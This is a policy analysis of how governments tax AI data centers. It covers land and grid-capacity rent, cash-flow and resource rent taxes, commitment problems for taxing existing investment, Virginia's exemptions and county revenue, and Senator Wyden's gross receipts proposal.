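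Britain's government has asked for views on auctions but hasn't adopted them. Its main proposal would give freed-up grid capacity to projects that ministers consider strategically important, including those in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for large AI data centers. The rent would go to the chosen companies. Ofgem's *Proposed data centre connection reforms* proposes a commitment fee, which the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, in *Ofgem proposes to increase costs and tighten grid connection procedures*, puts at £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, or about £24 to £71 million for a 100-megawatt project. Developers that build would get the whole fee back, so it may drive out speculators, but those developers would keep the rent.

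In the podcast *How will data centers pay for power?*, Kavulla agreed that Texas also rations access without charging for it. Virginia has a capacity charge much like Ohio's, according to the Belfer Center, and large users there pay 85 percent of transmission capacity costs while they are still building up their demand. Such charges collect rent only if regulators set them above the cost of the lines.

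### How governments tax oil and mining

Oil fields raise the same problem, because their income is partly rent and partly a normal return on drilling. In 1948 the economist E. Cary Brown described a cash-flow tax, which leaves the normal return untaxed. The government pays a share of every cost when the company incurs it and takes the same share of every receipt. In 1975 Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed a version for mining, the resource rent tax, in which the government pays nothing up front. The company carries its costs forward with interest and pays tax only once its receipts have covered them.

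Suppose a project costs $100 million, the required return is 6 percent and the tax rate is 50 percent. The table shows what the government gains after a year, counting 6 percent interest on anything it paid at the start.

| The project brings in | Cash-flow tax | Resource rent tax |
|---|---|---|
| $130 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| $106 million | $0 | $0 |
| $60 million | −$23 million | $0 |

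Neither tax discourages a project that only just earns its 6 percent. But the resource rent tax takes half of the big successes and shares none of the losses from failures, so a cautious investor may turn down a risky project that a cash-flow tax would leave attractive. Australia has used a resource rent tax on offshore petroleum since the 1980s. Norway's petroleum tax has worked as a cash-flow tax since 2022, and together with ordinary company tax it takes 78 percent of profits.

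The same design could tax the rent in a data center without an assessor deciding whether it comes from the land, a place in the queue or a lucky power contract. Korinek and Lockwood see a cash-flow tax as a way to isolate rent, but warn that governments find it hard to treat losses and gains alike, and that a high return may only be compensation for risk. Data centers add another difficulty because a company that runs its own AI service in its own data center decides what one part of the business charges the other, whereas oil has a world price.

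### What Georgists say about data centers

Modern Georgists mostly don't want to tax compute. *Taxing Tech Rents*, a page on a Georgist wiki, gives compute, token and robot taxes a provisional D, because they fall on inputs and companies can usually pass them on. It gives cash-flow taxes a B. It also warns that the case for taxing technology companies is less certain than the strong case for taxing land, because the companies' high profits may be a reward for better products.

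In the Progress and Poverty article, Greg Miller of the Center for Land Economics wants communities to welcome data centers, stop subsidizing them and bargain harder. Miller criticizes the Chandler, Arizona, city council for rejecting a $2.5 billion project that would have paid $10.2 million a year in property tax. Miller suggests negotiating payments at or above the normal property tax and spending the money on residents' electricity bills and public construction. Negotiated payments would work best for a town with a rare site.

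Henry George wrote in 1879 that if machines did all the work, "Wages would be nothing, and interest would be nothing, while rent would take everything." He reasoned that people can build more machines but not more land. Most of the money spent on a data center goes on chips, which are machines, so data centers are a long way from the point where rent takes everything.

### Objections to taxing land

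Critics doubt that assessors can separate the value of land from the value of improvements to it. Trammell and Patel give the example of farmland, which nobody prices separately from its irrigation system. In *Some arguments against a land value tax*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett adds that officials who want more revenue have a reason to count improvements as land. Doucet argues in *Does Georgism Work, Part 3* that valuations only need to be accurate enough, and assessors in many American states already list land and buildings separately. For data centers, the hard part to separate is the power. A substation that the company paid for is an improvement, and the right to draw power from a crowded line is closer to land, but a buyer pays one price for both.

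Pittsburgh taxed land at a higher rate than buildings for decades, and from 1980 the land rate was more than five times as high. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab found that the value of building permits rose by about 70 percent in the 1980s compared with the previous two decades, while it fell in most similar cities. They attributed much of the increase to a shortage of office space, and thought the land tax helped mainly by letting the city avoid raising other taxes. Pittsburgh dropped the system in 2001, after a reassessment sharply raised many land values and homeowners protested their tax bills.

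The tax base is also small. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5 percent of world income, and a tax on them can't raise more than that, because nobody will want to own a site that is taxed more than it earns. Even taking all the rent would replace only about a fifth of US taxes if the American share is similar. Barnett estimates that land and natural resources make up 13 percent of the world's wealth. An earlier estimate of 6 percent left out urban land, which the World Bank counts as produced capital. The 13 percent rests on the World Bank's assumption that urban land is worth 24 percent of buildings and equipment in every country. Total wealth here also includes people's future earnings, so the share of land and resources would grow if AI made those earnings less valuable. Trammell and Patel expect resources to take a larger share of income eventually, but perhaps not for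 a long time.

Barnett's main objection to a land value tax, which he credits to Zachary Gochenour and Bryan Caplan, is that it discourages search. If a landowner spends money looking for oil and finds it, the land is worth more, and a full land value tax takes the gain. Data center developers search in a similar way when they look for a neglected substation or a spare gas pipeline near cheap land. A commenter on Barnett's post replied that governments already auction licenses to explore for oil and companies still explore. Barnett answered that they might explore more if they kept more of the gain. A cash-flow tax handles this problem better than a land value tax because it lets developers deduct the cost of searching, including searches that find nothing.

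A land value tax can also fall on value that large landowners create themselves. Econlib (2012) gives the example of Disney, which would have owed more under such a tax because building its Florida park raised the value of the surrounding land it had already bought. Most homeowners can ignore this problem, but a developer with a 2,000-acre campus can't, because bringing power and fiber to the first building raises the value of all the empty plots. Assessors could value those plots as if the developer had never arrived, but they would have to guess at that value for decades.

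Barnett also worries about precedent. People bought their land expecting to keep its value, and if a government takes most of that value, owners of factories and other durable property may expect the same treatment. Another reader suggested taxing only increases in land value from the day the tax begins. If the $23 trillion of American land grew in value by 4 percent a year, an 80 percent tax on the increase would raise about $0.7 trillion a year. This would spare people who bought land at today's prices, but it would still apply to a farmer whose field becomes valuable next year because a new power line runs past it.

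## Can a government tax what is already built without deterring the next investment?

A finished data center earns quasi-rent, which is income the owner needed to justify building it but doesn't need to keep running it. A government could take most of that income for a year or so without losing the data center. But companies planning their next site know this, and they will build less, build elsewhere or ask for a guarantee first.

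### Why a good promise is tempting to break

The problem arises even when officials are neither greedy nor short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, assumed a government that wants what its citizens want. They showed that the best policy to announce before people act is usually no longer best once they have acted. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent. For example, a government may want to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, but once the houses are there, its best choice is to build a levee. People build the houses because they expect the levee.

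*Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government* (Fischer, 1980) analyzed the same problem for taxes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) gives a simplified version, in which people decide how much to save in one period and how much to work in the next. Before they save, the best plan under Ramsey's rule is to tax both capital and wages. Afterward the amount of capital can't change, so the best plan under the same rule is to take all the income from capital before taxing wages. If the government needs a lot of money, savers expect a 100 percent tax on capital income and save nothing.

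This example uses data centers in place of savings. Suppose ten companies are each considering a $1 billion data center in the same state. Each data center would run for one year and then be worthless. Investors want 6 percent, so a data center has to earn $1,060 million after tax. The best site would earn $1,160 million before tax, the next $1,150 million, and so on down to $1,070 million. The state needs to raise $500 million by taxing data centers or wages.

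If the state could commit to a tax of $50 million per data center, six companies would build, though the sixth would barely find it worthwhile. A year later, with the six data centers finished, the state reconsiders its taxes. A wage tax makes people work less, but a higher tax on the data centers would not close any of them, because each would lose over $1 billion by closing. So the state drops the wage tax and charges each data center $83 million, which leaves four of the six companies with less than the 6 percent return they required.

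Companies can work out their tax before they build. Five data centers would each owe $100 million, more than the fifth could pay, and a single one would owe the whole $500 million, so no company builds.

| | Data centers built | Tax from data centers | Tax from wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state keeps a binding promise | 6 | $300 million | $200 million |
| The state breaks it by surprise | 6 | $500 million | $0 |
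| Companies expect the state to break it | 0 | $0 | $500 million |

The wage tax is about two and a half times as high in the last row as in the first, so it wastes about six times as much. Nobody receives the $450 million that six data centers would have earned above their costs.

The result depends on how much revenue the state needs. If it needed only $300 million, it would charge six data centers $50 million each even if it had promised nothing, and all six would build. Investing is therefore riskier where the government is short of money, whatever it announces.

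Real governments deal with the same companies repeatedly, so concern for their reputation can restrain them. Kydland and Prescott also suggested that tax rules should take effect only after a two-year delay. An American data center takes about that long to build, so the delay would protect the owner for very little of the site's life.

Even a short delay before a tax takes effect may protect investment more than it seems to. *Fiscal Policy with Limited-Time Commitment* (Clymo and Lanteri, 2016) studies governments that can fix taxes only a limited time ahead. In some of its models, where the government must balance its budget every year, fixing taxes one year ahead works as well as a permanent promise. This is because each government inherits the taxes for its own year and sets next year's while companies can still respond by investing less. In another model, one year of commitment closes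 only about a third of the gap between no commitment and a permanent one, but introducing it is still worth as much as a permanent 1.7 percent rise in consumption. Nearly all US states must balance their budgets, but these models describe a single economy with one tax rate for old and new capital. A government that can tax old capital separately has a stronger temptation to tax it heavily.

### What happened to mines and oil fields

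The economist Raymond Vernon described the same pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the obsolescing bargain. Before a mine exists, the host country has an unproven deposit and the company can go elsewhere, so the company gets generous terms. Once the mine is working, the risk is past and the company can't move the mine. The original terms then look too generous to the host, which reopens them.

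Saudi Arabia's 1933 oil concession exempted its American holder from taxes. In 1950, after oil production had begun, the kingdom introduced an income tax that took half the profits of that company's successor, Aramco. Aramco accepted it, partly because it could subtract the payments from its American taxes. Chile went further and nationalized its American-owned copper mines in 1971.

Outright seizure was less common than these cases suggest. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted more than 1,500 foreign-owned firms that developing countries took over between 1960 and 1976, which he estimated was under 5 percent of all foreign-owned firms in those countries. Seizures then became rare until oil prices rose in the 2000s. The economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin found that governments were more likely to nationalize oil when its price was high and when few institutions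 could constrain the country's leaders. Tax increases and renegotiated contracts are harder to count but probably much more common than seizures.

Kobrin also tested Vernon's idea on American manufacturers abroad and found little sign that their bargaining position weakened with time. The manufacturers kept bringing in new products and technology that the host country couldn't get without them. Vernon had expected this exception, which matters for data centers.

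Investors have tried several ways of protecting themselves:

- **Building in stages.** Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall showed in a 1994 model why investment under threat of seizure starts small and grows. The stages that a company hasn't yet built are what the host loses by overcharging.
- **Contracts that fix taxes.** Zambia sold its copper mines around 2000 with tax terms guaranteed for 15 to 20 years, then canceled the guarantees in 2008 after copper prices soared. Chile bargained instead. After its 2010 earthquake it offered mining companies a longer guarantee if they paid more for a few years, and most accepted.
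- **Investment treaties.** American treaties mostly leave out ordinary taxes and cover only those so heavy that they amount to seizure. A review of dozens of studies by Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki found that treaties' effect on foreign investment was close to zero.

Britain openly tried to tax old investment and spare new investment. In May 2022 it added a 25 percent levy on North Sea oil and gas profits, with tax relief that gave companies back about 91 pence of each pound they invested. In January 2023 it raised the levy to 35 percent but kept the relief at about 91 pence. In November 2024 it raised the levy to 38 percent and abolished the levy's investment allowance, which cut the relief to about 84 pence. Over the same period it moved the levy's end date from 2025 to 2030. New investors kept most of their up-front relief, but the tax on their projects' later profits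 rose twice and will last longer than the government first said.

### Data centers are only partly like mines

Chips are the part of a data center least like a mine because they need regular replacement. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) uses a five-year replacement cycle, though it notes that more companies are keeping equipment longer. In fiscal 2025, operators reported investing $48.6 billion in the state, including $33.2 billion in equipment and software that Virginia exempts from sales tax. The department counts existing data center jobs as partly at risk because a site could become obsolete and close if its owner stopped replacing equipment.

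This gives a county something to lose. Suppose it taxes the value of equipment, and then raises the rate so far that owners stop replacing anything. It collects more per dollar of equipment, but the total value shrinks at the depreciation rate *d*. If the county discounts future revenue at a yearly rate *ρ*, the increase pays only if it multiplies the old tax rate by more than

1 + *d* / *ρ*

The table shows this threshold for equipment that loses 20 percent of its value a year and buildings that lose 3 percent.

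| How the county values the future | Equipment | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts at 5% a year | 5 times | 1.6 times |
| Discounts at 25%, like officials who expect to leave soon | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |

A patient county has little reason to drive away the chips, but it could gain from a much smaller tax increase on buildings. Expected growth gives it more reason to hold back. If the stock of equipment would otherwise grow by 3 percent a year, the first threshold rises from 5 to 12.5. A county that has run out of land or power can't expect that growth, so it has less reason to hold back.

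Henrico County's 2025 increase multiplied its tax rate on computer equipment by 6.5. On this calculation, the county would come out ahead on its equipment tax even if no owner ever replaced another server. Prince William's increase multiplied its rate by 1.7, and that county comes out ahead only if owners eventually keep almost half their equipment there. Henrico's very low rate helped it attract companies, but it also meant the county had little revenue to lose by raising the rate. A company therefore probably has more reason to trust that a moderate rate will last than a very low one.

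The grid connection makes it harder for an owner to leave. At 6 percent, sales tax on a full set of new equipment for a 100-megawatt site would be about $156 million, while a one-year delay costs such a site $543 million in the Carnegie model. An owner who would have to wait a year for power elsewhere would pay the tax and re-equip the building, but an owner with spare power at another site would not. Chips therefore give a company leverage only if it has power for them at another site, which the largest cloud companies often do and a firm with one campus doesn't.

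A tax on equipment is sustainable only at a level owners will accept each time they replace the equipment. A tax on the building or its power connection can stay higher, up to the value of getting power sooner than other sites can, but it must fall as waiting times elsewhere shorten.

### The promises now in force

Virginia's exemption is the most valuable of these promises. It runs to June 2035, with extensions to 2040 and 2050 for operators that meet further targets (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). The 2040 extension requires $35 billion of investment and 1,000 jobs, and the 2050 one requires $100 billion and 2,500 jobs. Each company signs a memorandum of understanding with the state's economic development agency. Few competing states set an end date, according to *Examining the impacts of Virginia's data center industry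 and site location criteria* (George Mason University, Old Dominion University and Virginia Tech, 2022), which the agency commissioned.

In 2026 the Virginia Senate tried to end the exemption on January 1, 2027, more than eight years early, even for companies that already held agreements. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Tax Exemption Changes Still Holding Up Virginia Budget* reported that House Democrats and the governor's office worried about going against those agreements. Luke Torian, who chairs the House budget committee, argued that companies in every industry might come to doubt Virginia as a partner, according to Virginia Business. Louise Lucas, the senator leading the repeal, told a public meeting that trillion-dollar companies were "whining about paying their fair share" (E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*).

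The June compromise kept the promised exemption but took back part of its value by taxing electricity, which the exemption didn't cover. Data center operators now pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until June 2028, including on power they generate themselves. A 100-megawatt site running at full capacity all year owes nearly $10 million, close to a third of its annual savings from the exemption if those total $156 million every five years. The law caps the tax at $600 million a year across all operators, so growth in data centers' annual use beyond about 55 terawatt-hours brings in no more revenue. Wingfield advises operators to check who bears new taxes under their leases and power contracts, and to allow for further changes. Legislators are studying other ways to collect money from the industry, with recommendations due by December 15.

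Local governments more often promise a fixed bill. In a payment in lieu of taxes, a company pays an agreed sum instead of the normal property tax, often for ten years or more. Georgia counties do this through a development authority, which takes legal title to the property and leases it back to the company. Mississippi allows a negotiated fee as low as one third of the normal tax. A fixed bill protects the company from a higher local rate or a new valuation, but it keeps the county from sharing in any rise in the site's value.

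### Who keeps the old terms

A government that ends a tax break can let companies that already have it keep it, which Americans call grandfathering. For example, when a Texas program that limited school property taxes on large projects expired at the end of 2022, agreements already signed stayed in force.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) reports bills to repeal or restrict data center tax breaks in at least 25 states. Eight states passed one, but only Maine, which has almost no large data centers, repealed its tax breaks entirely. Governors in Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their programs. A pause that affects only new applicants breaks no promise, which helps explain why it is easier than repeal. But it gives companies with old agreements an advantage over newcomers, and announcing a deadline encourages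 companies to sign up before it.

Courts may enforce grandfathering even if a legislature doesn't want it. The US Constitution bars states from passing laws that impair contracts, and in *New Jersey v. Wilson* (1812) the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's repeal of a tax exemption that the colony had attached to a piece of land in 1758. Since 1830, however, the Court has refused to assume that a state gave up its power to tax unless the state said so clearly, so much depends on the wording of each agreement.

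### What a long promise gives away

Virginia's sales tax exemption covers replacement equipment as well as the first purchase. The table shows the sales tax the state gives up on a hypothetical 100-megawatt site that opens in 2026 with $2.6 billion of equipment, if the owner replaces everything every five years at the same cost. The tax rate is 6 percent, and future amounts are discounted at 6 percent a year.

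| The exemption covers | Sets of equipment | Tax given up | Value in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first purchase only | 1 | $156 million | $156 million |
| Purchases until 2035 | 2 | $312 million | $273 million |
| Purchases until 2040 | 3 | $468 million | $360 million |
| Purchases until 2050 | 5 | $780 million | $473 million |

These are upper limits, since a state gives up nothing on equipment that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. But owners who already have a building and a power connection have good reason to stay, so the share that would otherwise have gone elsewhere is probably lower for later sets of equipment than for the first. The state would have had the most bargaining power in the later years of the promise.

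A long-term tax promise also commits a state to the errors in its original forecast. According to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group, the state's exemption cost $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025, about 900 times the first estimate, and five companies received 82 percent of the benefit in 2023. Those companies also choose sites across the country, so a broken promise would affect most of the market at once.

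Separate promises for the building and the equipment would cost the state less. Owners can't remove a building, so they need a long guarantee on it. That guarantee is cheap because a 1 percent property tax on the $1.2 billion fixed part of this site brings in $12 million a year. For equipment, five years' notice of any change would let owners recover the cost of what they had bought under the old terms, and the state could set new terms for the next set. The guarantee on the building would have to limit the owner's total bill, including taxes on electricity, or the state could repeat what Virginia did in June.

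## What do governments collect from data centers now, and what have they proposed?

Virginia waives its sales tax on data center equipment, but its counties tax the same equipment every year. Loudoun County expects nearly $1.3 billion from data centers in the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, about 40 percent of its general fund, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026). In *Workloads Watts Where They Land* (2025), Rizer, who runs the county's economic development office, put the share at 38 percent a year earlier, from data centers on less than 3 percent of the county's land. Loudoun has spent the money on schools and roads, and has cut its real estate tax rate from $1.285 per $100 of value in fiscal 2012 to $0.805.

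The Commonwealth Institute attributes all $1.3 billion to the tax on equipment, but that figure probably includes the tax on buildings, since Rizer's similar share covers all data center revenue. Equipment has long brought in more than buildings. NetChoice, a technology trade group, cites county staff figures for fiscal 2020: about $330 million from computer equipment, $70 million from real estate, $20 million from furniture and fixtures, and under $3 million from business licenses.

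Neighboring Prince William County collects about as much tax from data centers' buildings and land as from their computers. The county's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026) lists $221.8 million from real estate and $218.1 million from computer equipment, out of a total of $465.9 million. Assessors valued the vacant land set aside for data centers at $5.2 billion, nearly a quarter of the value of all data center real estate in the county, so it brings in roughly $50 million a year before anyone builds on it.

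Prince William's 2024 tax increase evidently didn't stop owners from buying equipment. The purchase price of the equipment they reported rose from $15.7 billion in tax year 2024 to $21.1 billion in 2025, though they had probably ordered much of it before the increase. The county has since raised the rate twice more, to $4.50 per $100.

### Why the income from equipment is volatile

Loudoun taxes equipment on a share of its original price that shrinks each year. Until 2025 the share started at 50 percent. Bisnow describes this fast write-down as one of the county's main attractions for developers. The tax advisory firm DMA published the old and new schedules. The last column applies the county's rate of $4.15 per $100 to servers that cost $100 million.

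| Tax year after purchase | Taxable share before 2026 | Taxable share from 2026 | Tax from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | $2.5 million |
| 2 | 40% | 45% | $1.9 million |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | $1.2 million |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | $0.6 million |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | $0.4 million |
| 6 | None | 5% | $0.2 million |

The total comes to nearly 7 percent of the purchase price, slightly more than the sales tax that Virginia waives. The county collects more than a third of it in the first year. If companies normally bought the same amount of equipment every year and scrapped it after six years, a one-year halt in purchases would cut the county's equipment tax revenue by 36 percent.

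The county's forecasts have been both too low and too high. In fiscal 2018 it budgeted $154.9 million from business computer equipment and collected $195.2 million, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend*. During the pandemic, equipment was worth $10.1 billion instead of the expected $11.2 billion, which left the county $60 million short. Staff suspected chip shortages or other supply problems (Data Center Dynamics' *Loudoun County budget hit by data center $60m tax revenue shortfall*). Staff also once projected $1.37 billion from equipment alone by fiscal 2026, more than the county now expects from data centers in total in fiscal 2027.

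In 2023 Loudoun created a reserve fund, with a target of 10 percent of its yearly property tax revenue from data centers. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reported that the fund held $80 million and that the budget would add $47.7 million. The fund could cover a bad forecast, but if half of the $1.3 billion comes from equipment, a year without purchases would cost the county about $235 million, nearly twice what the fund would hold after that addition.

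Prince William County taxes computers on 50 percent of their cost in the first year and only 5 percent from the fifth year on. The $21.1 billion of equipment in the county had a taxable value of only $5.9 billion. The county's finance staff expect steadier revenue because companies now keep servers for five or six years instead of three or four, but a server adds almost nothing to revenue after its fourth year.

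To keep its income up, Loudoun has to keep approving data centers or persuade owners to refill old ones, and residents increasingly object to new ones. In Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026), a retired teacher said she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop them. In its latest budget, the county puts some of the windfall toward construction it would otherwise have borrowed for, according to the Loudoun County Preservation and Conservation Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). This is a sensible use of unreliable money, because a county can postpone a road more easily than a teacher's salary. But data centers still account for 69 percent of this year's growth in local taxes.

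### What the exemptions cost

The sales tax Virginia gives up through its data center exemption has grown even faster than its counties' data center revenue. According to JLARC, earlier estimates of $80 million to $100 million a year were low because of poor reporting. Companies reported saving $1.29 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025. Over the decade to 2024, the exemption accounted for 53 percent of the state's spending on business incentives.

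The Virginia Department of Taxation expects the investments that companies made in fiscal 2025 to bring in $3.07 billion of state and local tax over five years, compared with $1.94 billion given up through the exemptions. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports opponents' claim that the exemptions cost much more than data centers pay in property tax, but on these estimates that doesn't hold for the state and its counties together. The state bears most of the cost, yet it gets only $0.99 billion of the expected revenue, while $2.08 billion goes to counties and cities such as Loudoun.

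The comparison also attributes all the investment to the exemption. Using the department's revenue estimates for both years combined, the exemption pays for itself only if at least 38 percent of the investment would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The department assumes that 90 percent would have. Justice and Shepherd estimate that Georgia gets back only about 9 cents in other state taxes for each dollar it gives up. Their estimate is lower partly because it leaves out local taxes and credits the exemption with a much smaller share of the activity.

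### Is an exemption a subsidy?

Walczak, the National Taxpayers Union and the Cato Institute defend these exemptions as ordinary tax design, because a sales tax should fall once, on the final customer. If a cloud company pays 6 percent on its servers and includes that in its prices, a bank that rents those servers pays part of the tax, and so do the bank's customers, who may also pay sales tax on what they buy. This is Diamond and Mirrlees's case against taxing inputs, applied to a state budget. On this view, Virginia should not collect the $1.94 billion.

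Good Jobs First, a group that tracks payments and tax breaks to companies, counts the exemptions as subsidies. Virginia's rules support this label because only companies that sign an agreement with the state and meet investment and hiring minimums qualify, so a small firm that buys the same server pays the tax. The Commonwealth Institute adds that families pay sales tax on most goods, including a 1 percent local tax on groceries, and that the tax takes a larger share of income from poor households.

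The neutral design also requires a tax on the final sale, but many American sales taxes don't cover online services. When a household in one of those states subscribes to a chatbot, neither the subscription nor the servers behind it are subject to sales tax. The theory would support exempting every business and taxing digital services, but it gives little support for exempting only the largest buyers of computers.

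### What states did in 2026

Virginia's June compromise created the country's first statewide tax aimed specifically at data center electricity, according to Taylor (2026), *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*. The tax lasts two years and is capped at $600 million a year, less than a third of what companies saved through the exemption in fiscal 2025.

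So far only Maine has repealed its data center tax breaks outright, but larger states may follow. Texas governor Greg Abbott has proposed ending his state's sales tax exemption for data centers. In polls that The Commonwealth Institute cites, the share of Virginia voters who would be comfortable with a data center in their community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026.

### Senator Wyden's plan

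In August 2026, Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed a federal tax on data center operators. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, by the committee's Democratic staff, would end three federal tax breaks for new data centers and charge their operators a yearly tax on gross receipts, meaning everything a business takes in before it subtracts costs. The staff give the rate only as "low single-digit."

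The tax breaks are Opportunity Zone funds, which reward investment in poor areas; the favorable treatment of rents paid to real estate investment trusts; and bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full price of equipment at once. Ending bonus depreciation would mainly change when taxes are paid. A one-gigawatt site contains $26 billion of equipment, so with a 21 percent profit tax the immediate deduction is worth $5.5 billion. Spread over five equal yearly deductions, it would be worth about $4.9 billion at 6 percent interest. The Treasury would collect about $4.4 billion more in the first year and give it back over the next four, so its lasting gain would be the interest, worth about 2 percent of the equipment's price.

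The receipts tax is harder to design because the largest companies run their own AI in their own buildings and may have no sale to tax. The staff would calculate minimum receipts for each site by adding a portion of what its buildings and equipment cost, yearly expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup typical of the technology industry. The company would owe tax on its actual or minimum receipts, whichever was higher. This rule would cover operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets, and sites where one customer uses more than half of the site's services and spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services.

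For those companies, the tax would often work as a tax on hardware and power. A company could lower its minimum receipts by buying fewer chips or using less electricity, but not by charging its own AI division less.

The staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate computer rooms, and small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies. All but the largest operators would also get relief for older equipment. If $1 million of a site's assets dated from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20 percent. This relief resembles promises made to existing investors in other tax changes, though the staff argue for it because older sites didn't cause the current boom.

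### Cato's arithmetic

Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, applied a 3 percent rate to the revenue of a model data center that Walczak designed. The site costs $1 billion, takes in $220 million a year and earns $33 million before tax, a 15 percent margin. Walczak estimates that federal, state and local taxes already take 24 percent of that profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80 percent in Santa Clara County, California. The new tax would add $6.6 million, or another 20 percent of profit, and leave the Santa Clara site with no profit.

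A receipts tax at rate *t* takes *t* / *m* of the profit of a business with margin *m*, so a 3 percent tax takes 20 percent of profit at a 15 percent margin and 30 percent at a 10 percent margin. At the lower margin, four of Walczak's 12 locations would face total taxes above 100 percent of profit. Michel is right that the tax would burden the least profitable operators most, although Wyden's staff say they are aiming at the companies most able to pay.

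The 100 percent figure is less reliable. Michel adds the whole $6.6 million, but companies can usually deduct business taxes from taxable profit. If they could deduct this one, the Santa Clara total would be about 96 percent. The calculation also assumes that operators can't raise prices. A 3.1 percent price increase would cover the whole tax, and a national tax would leave customers with few untaxed places to rent. Data centers also kept growing in Silicon Valley, which includes Santa Clara County, and that is hard to explain if taxes took 80 percent of profits there. Either margins are higher than 15 percent or customers already pay part of the tax.

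Michel also argues that profit taxes will capture the gains if AI succeeds. The Commonwealth Institute reports that Amazon paid 1.4 percent of its profits in federal tax in 2025 and Meta 3.6 percent. Part of the unpaid tax is only delayed, because deducting equipment costs immediately leaves smaller deductions for later years. But a company can keep postponing much of its tax as long as it buys more equipment each year.

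### Comparing the tax bases

The table applies five taxes to one AI site with a gigawatt of computing, using Epoch AI's cost figures of $26 billion for equipment and $12 billion for everything else. The property, equipment and electricity taxes use rates close to what Virginia or its counties charge, and the other two rates are illustrative. The equipment tax follows Loudoun's new schedule, assuming all equipment is replaced every five years.

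| Tax base | Rate | Yearly yield | Who knows the amount | How owners can shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings and fixtures | 1% of value | $120 million | Assessors estimate it | Appeal the valuation; build the next site elsewhere |
| Computer equipment | $4.15 per $100 of taxable value | $647 million in year 1, $108 million in year 5; average $345 million | Owners report cost and age | Delay replacement; put new chips elsewhere |
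| Electricity | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | $96 million | The meter records it | Send work to another site; buy more efficient chips |
| Reserved grid capacity | $100 per kilowatt | $100 million | The utility's contract states it | Reserve less; generate power on site |
| Gross receipts | 3% | $270–720 million | Company accounts, plus an estimate for in-house work | Shift revenue to another part of the business |

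The range for receipts is wide because nobody outside the companies knows what a site earns. The lower end assumes the site only covers its costs, roughly $9 billion a year based on Epoch AI's figures. The upper end uses Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of nearly $200 million a month for a new 100-megawatt site.

A tax on electricity brings in the steadiest revenue. Owners pay the same tax on a five-year-old rack as on a new one that draws the same power, so revenue doesn't fall as chips age. Owners also have reason to use all the power they can get while it is scarce. But the electricity tax rate would have to rise to about 4 cents to match the average yield of the equipment tax, and some computing work would move to other states over the network before the rate got that high.

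Taxes on equipment raise more at current rates, and the tax office needs only invoices. But taxing purchase cost treats companies unequally, because a firm that designs its own chips may report a lower cost than one that buys similar chips from Nvidia at a large markup. Loudoun taxes the equipment that is in the county on January 1 (Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*), so a company owes nothing for almost a year on servers that arrive on January 2.

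Local governments don't always know a data center's capacity. When owners don't report it, Prince William County's assessors estimate a building's megawatts from its plans, sometimes by counting backup generators. A utility or grid operator is better placed than a county to charge for capacity.

Building values are the hardest for owners to reduce and the hardest for assessors to establish. A 2022 Virginia law requires assessors to value generators, cooling systems and other data center fixtures by their replacement cost. Prince William County values the land and the building shell by the rent they could earn, so it has to combine two methods to value a single site.

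### What a national tax could raise

Suppose the United States has 30 gigawatts of AI data centers, the high end of Epoch AI's forecast for late 2027. Suppose also that every site has the costs Epoch AI estimates, runs at full power and replaces its equipment every five years, and that no company changes its behavior in response to the tax. Federal revenue is about $5 trillion a year.

| Tax on all US AI data centers | Yearly revenue | Share of federal revenue |
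|---|---|---|
| 1% on land, buildings and fixtures | $3.6 billion | 0.07% |
| Loudoun's equipment tax | $10 billion | 0.2% |
| Virginia's electricity tax, without the cap | $2.9 billion | 0.06% |
| $100 per kilowatt of reserved capacity | $3 billion | 0.06% |
| 3% on gross receipts | $8–22 billion | 0.2–0.4% |

The five taxes together would raise $28 billion to $41 billion, or less than 1 percent of federal revenue. At 20 gigawatts, the bottom of the forecast, the totals would be a third lower. Companies that pay federal profit tax could probably deduct the new taxes, which would reduce the net revenue by up to a fifth.

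A 10 percent fall in labor tax receipts would cost the federal government about $375 billion a year. To replace that, it would have to collect $12.5 billion a year from each of the 30 gigawatts of data centers. That is more than a gigawatt costs to own and run for a year, and about half of what it earns on the highest estimate. With a 3 percent tax on data center receipts, the government would need at least 520 gigawatts of data centers, close to the average output of all US power plants combined. That calculation uses rental prices that reflect a chip shortage, and they would probably fall long before anyone built that much capacity.

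## Would a tax on machines reach the profits AI makes?

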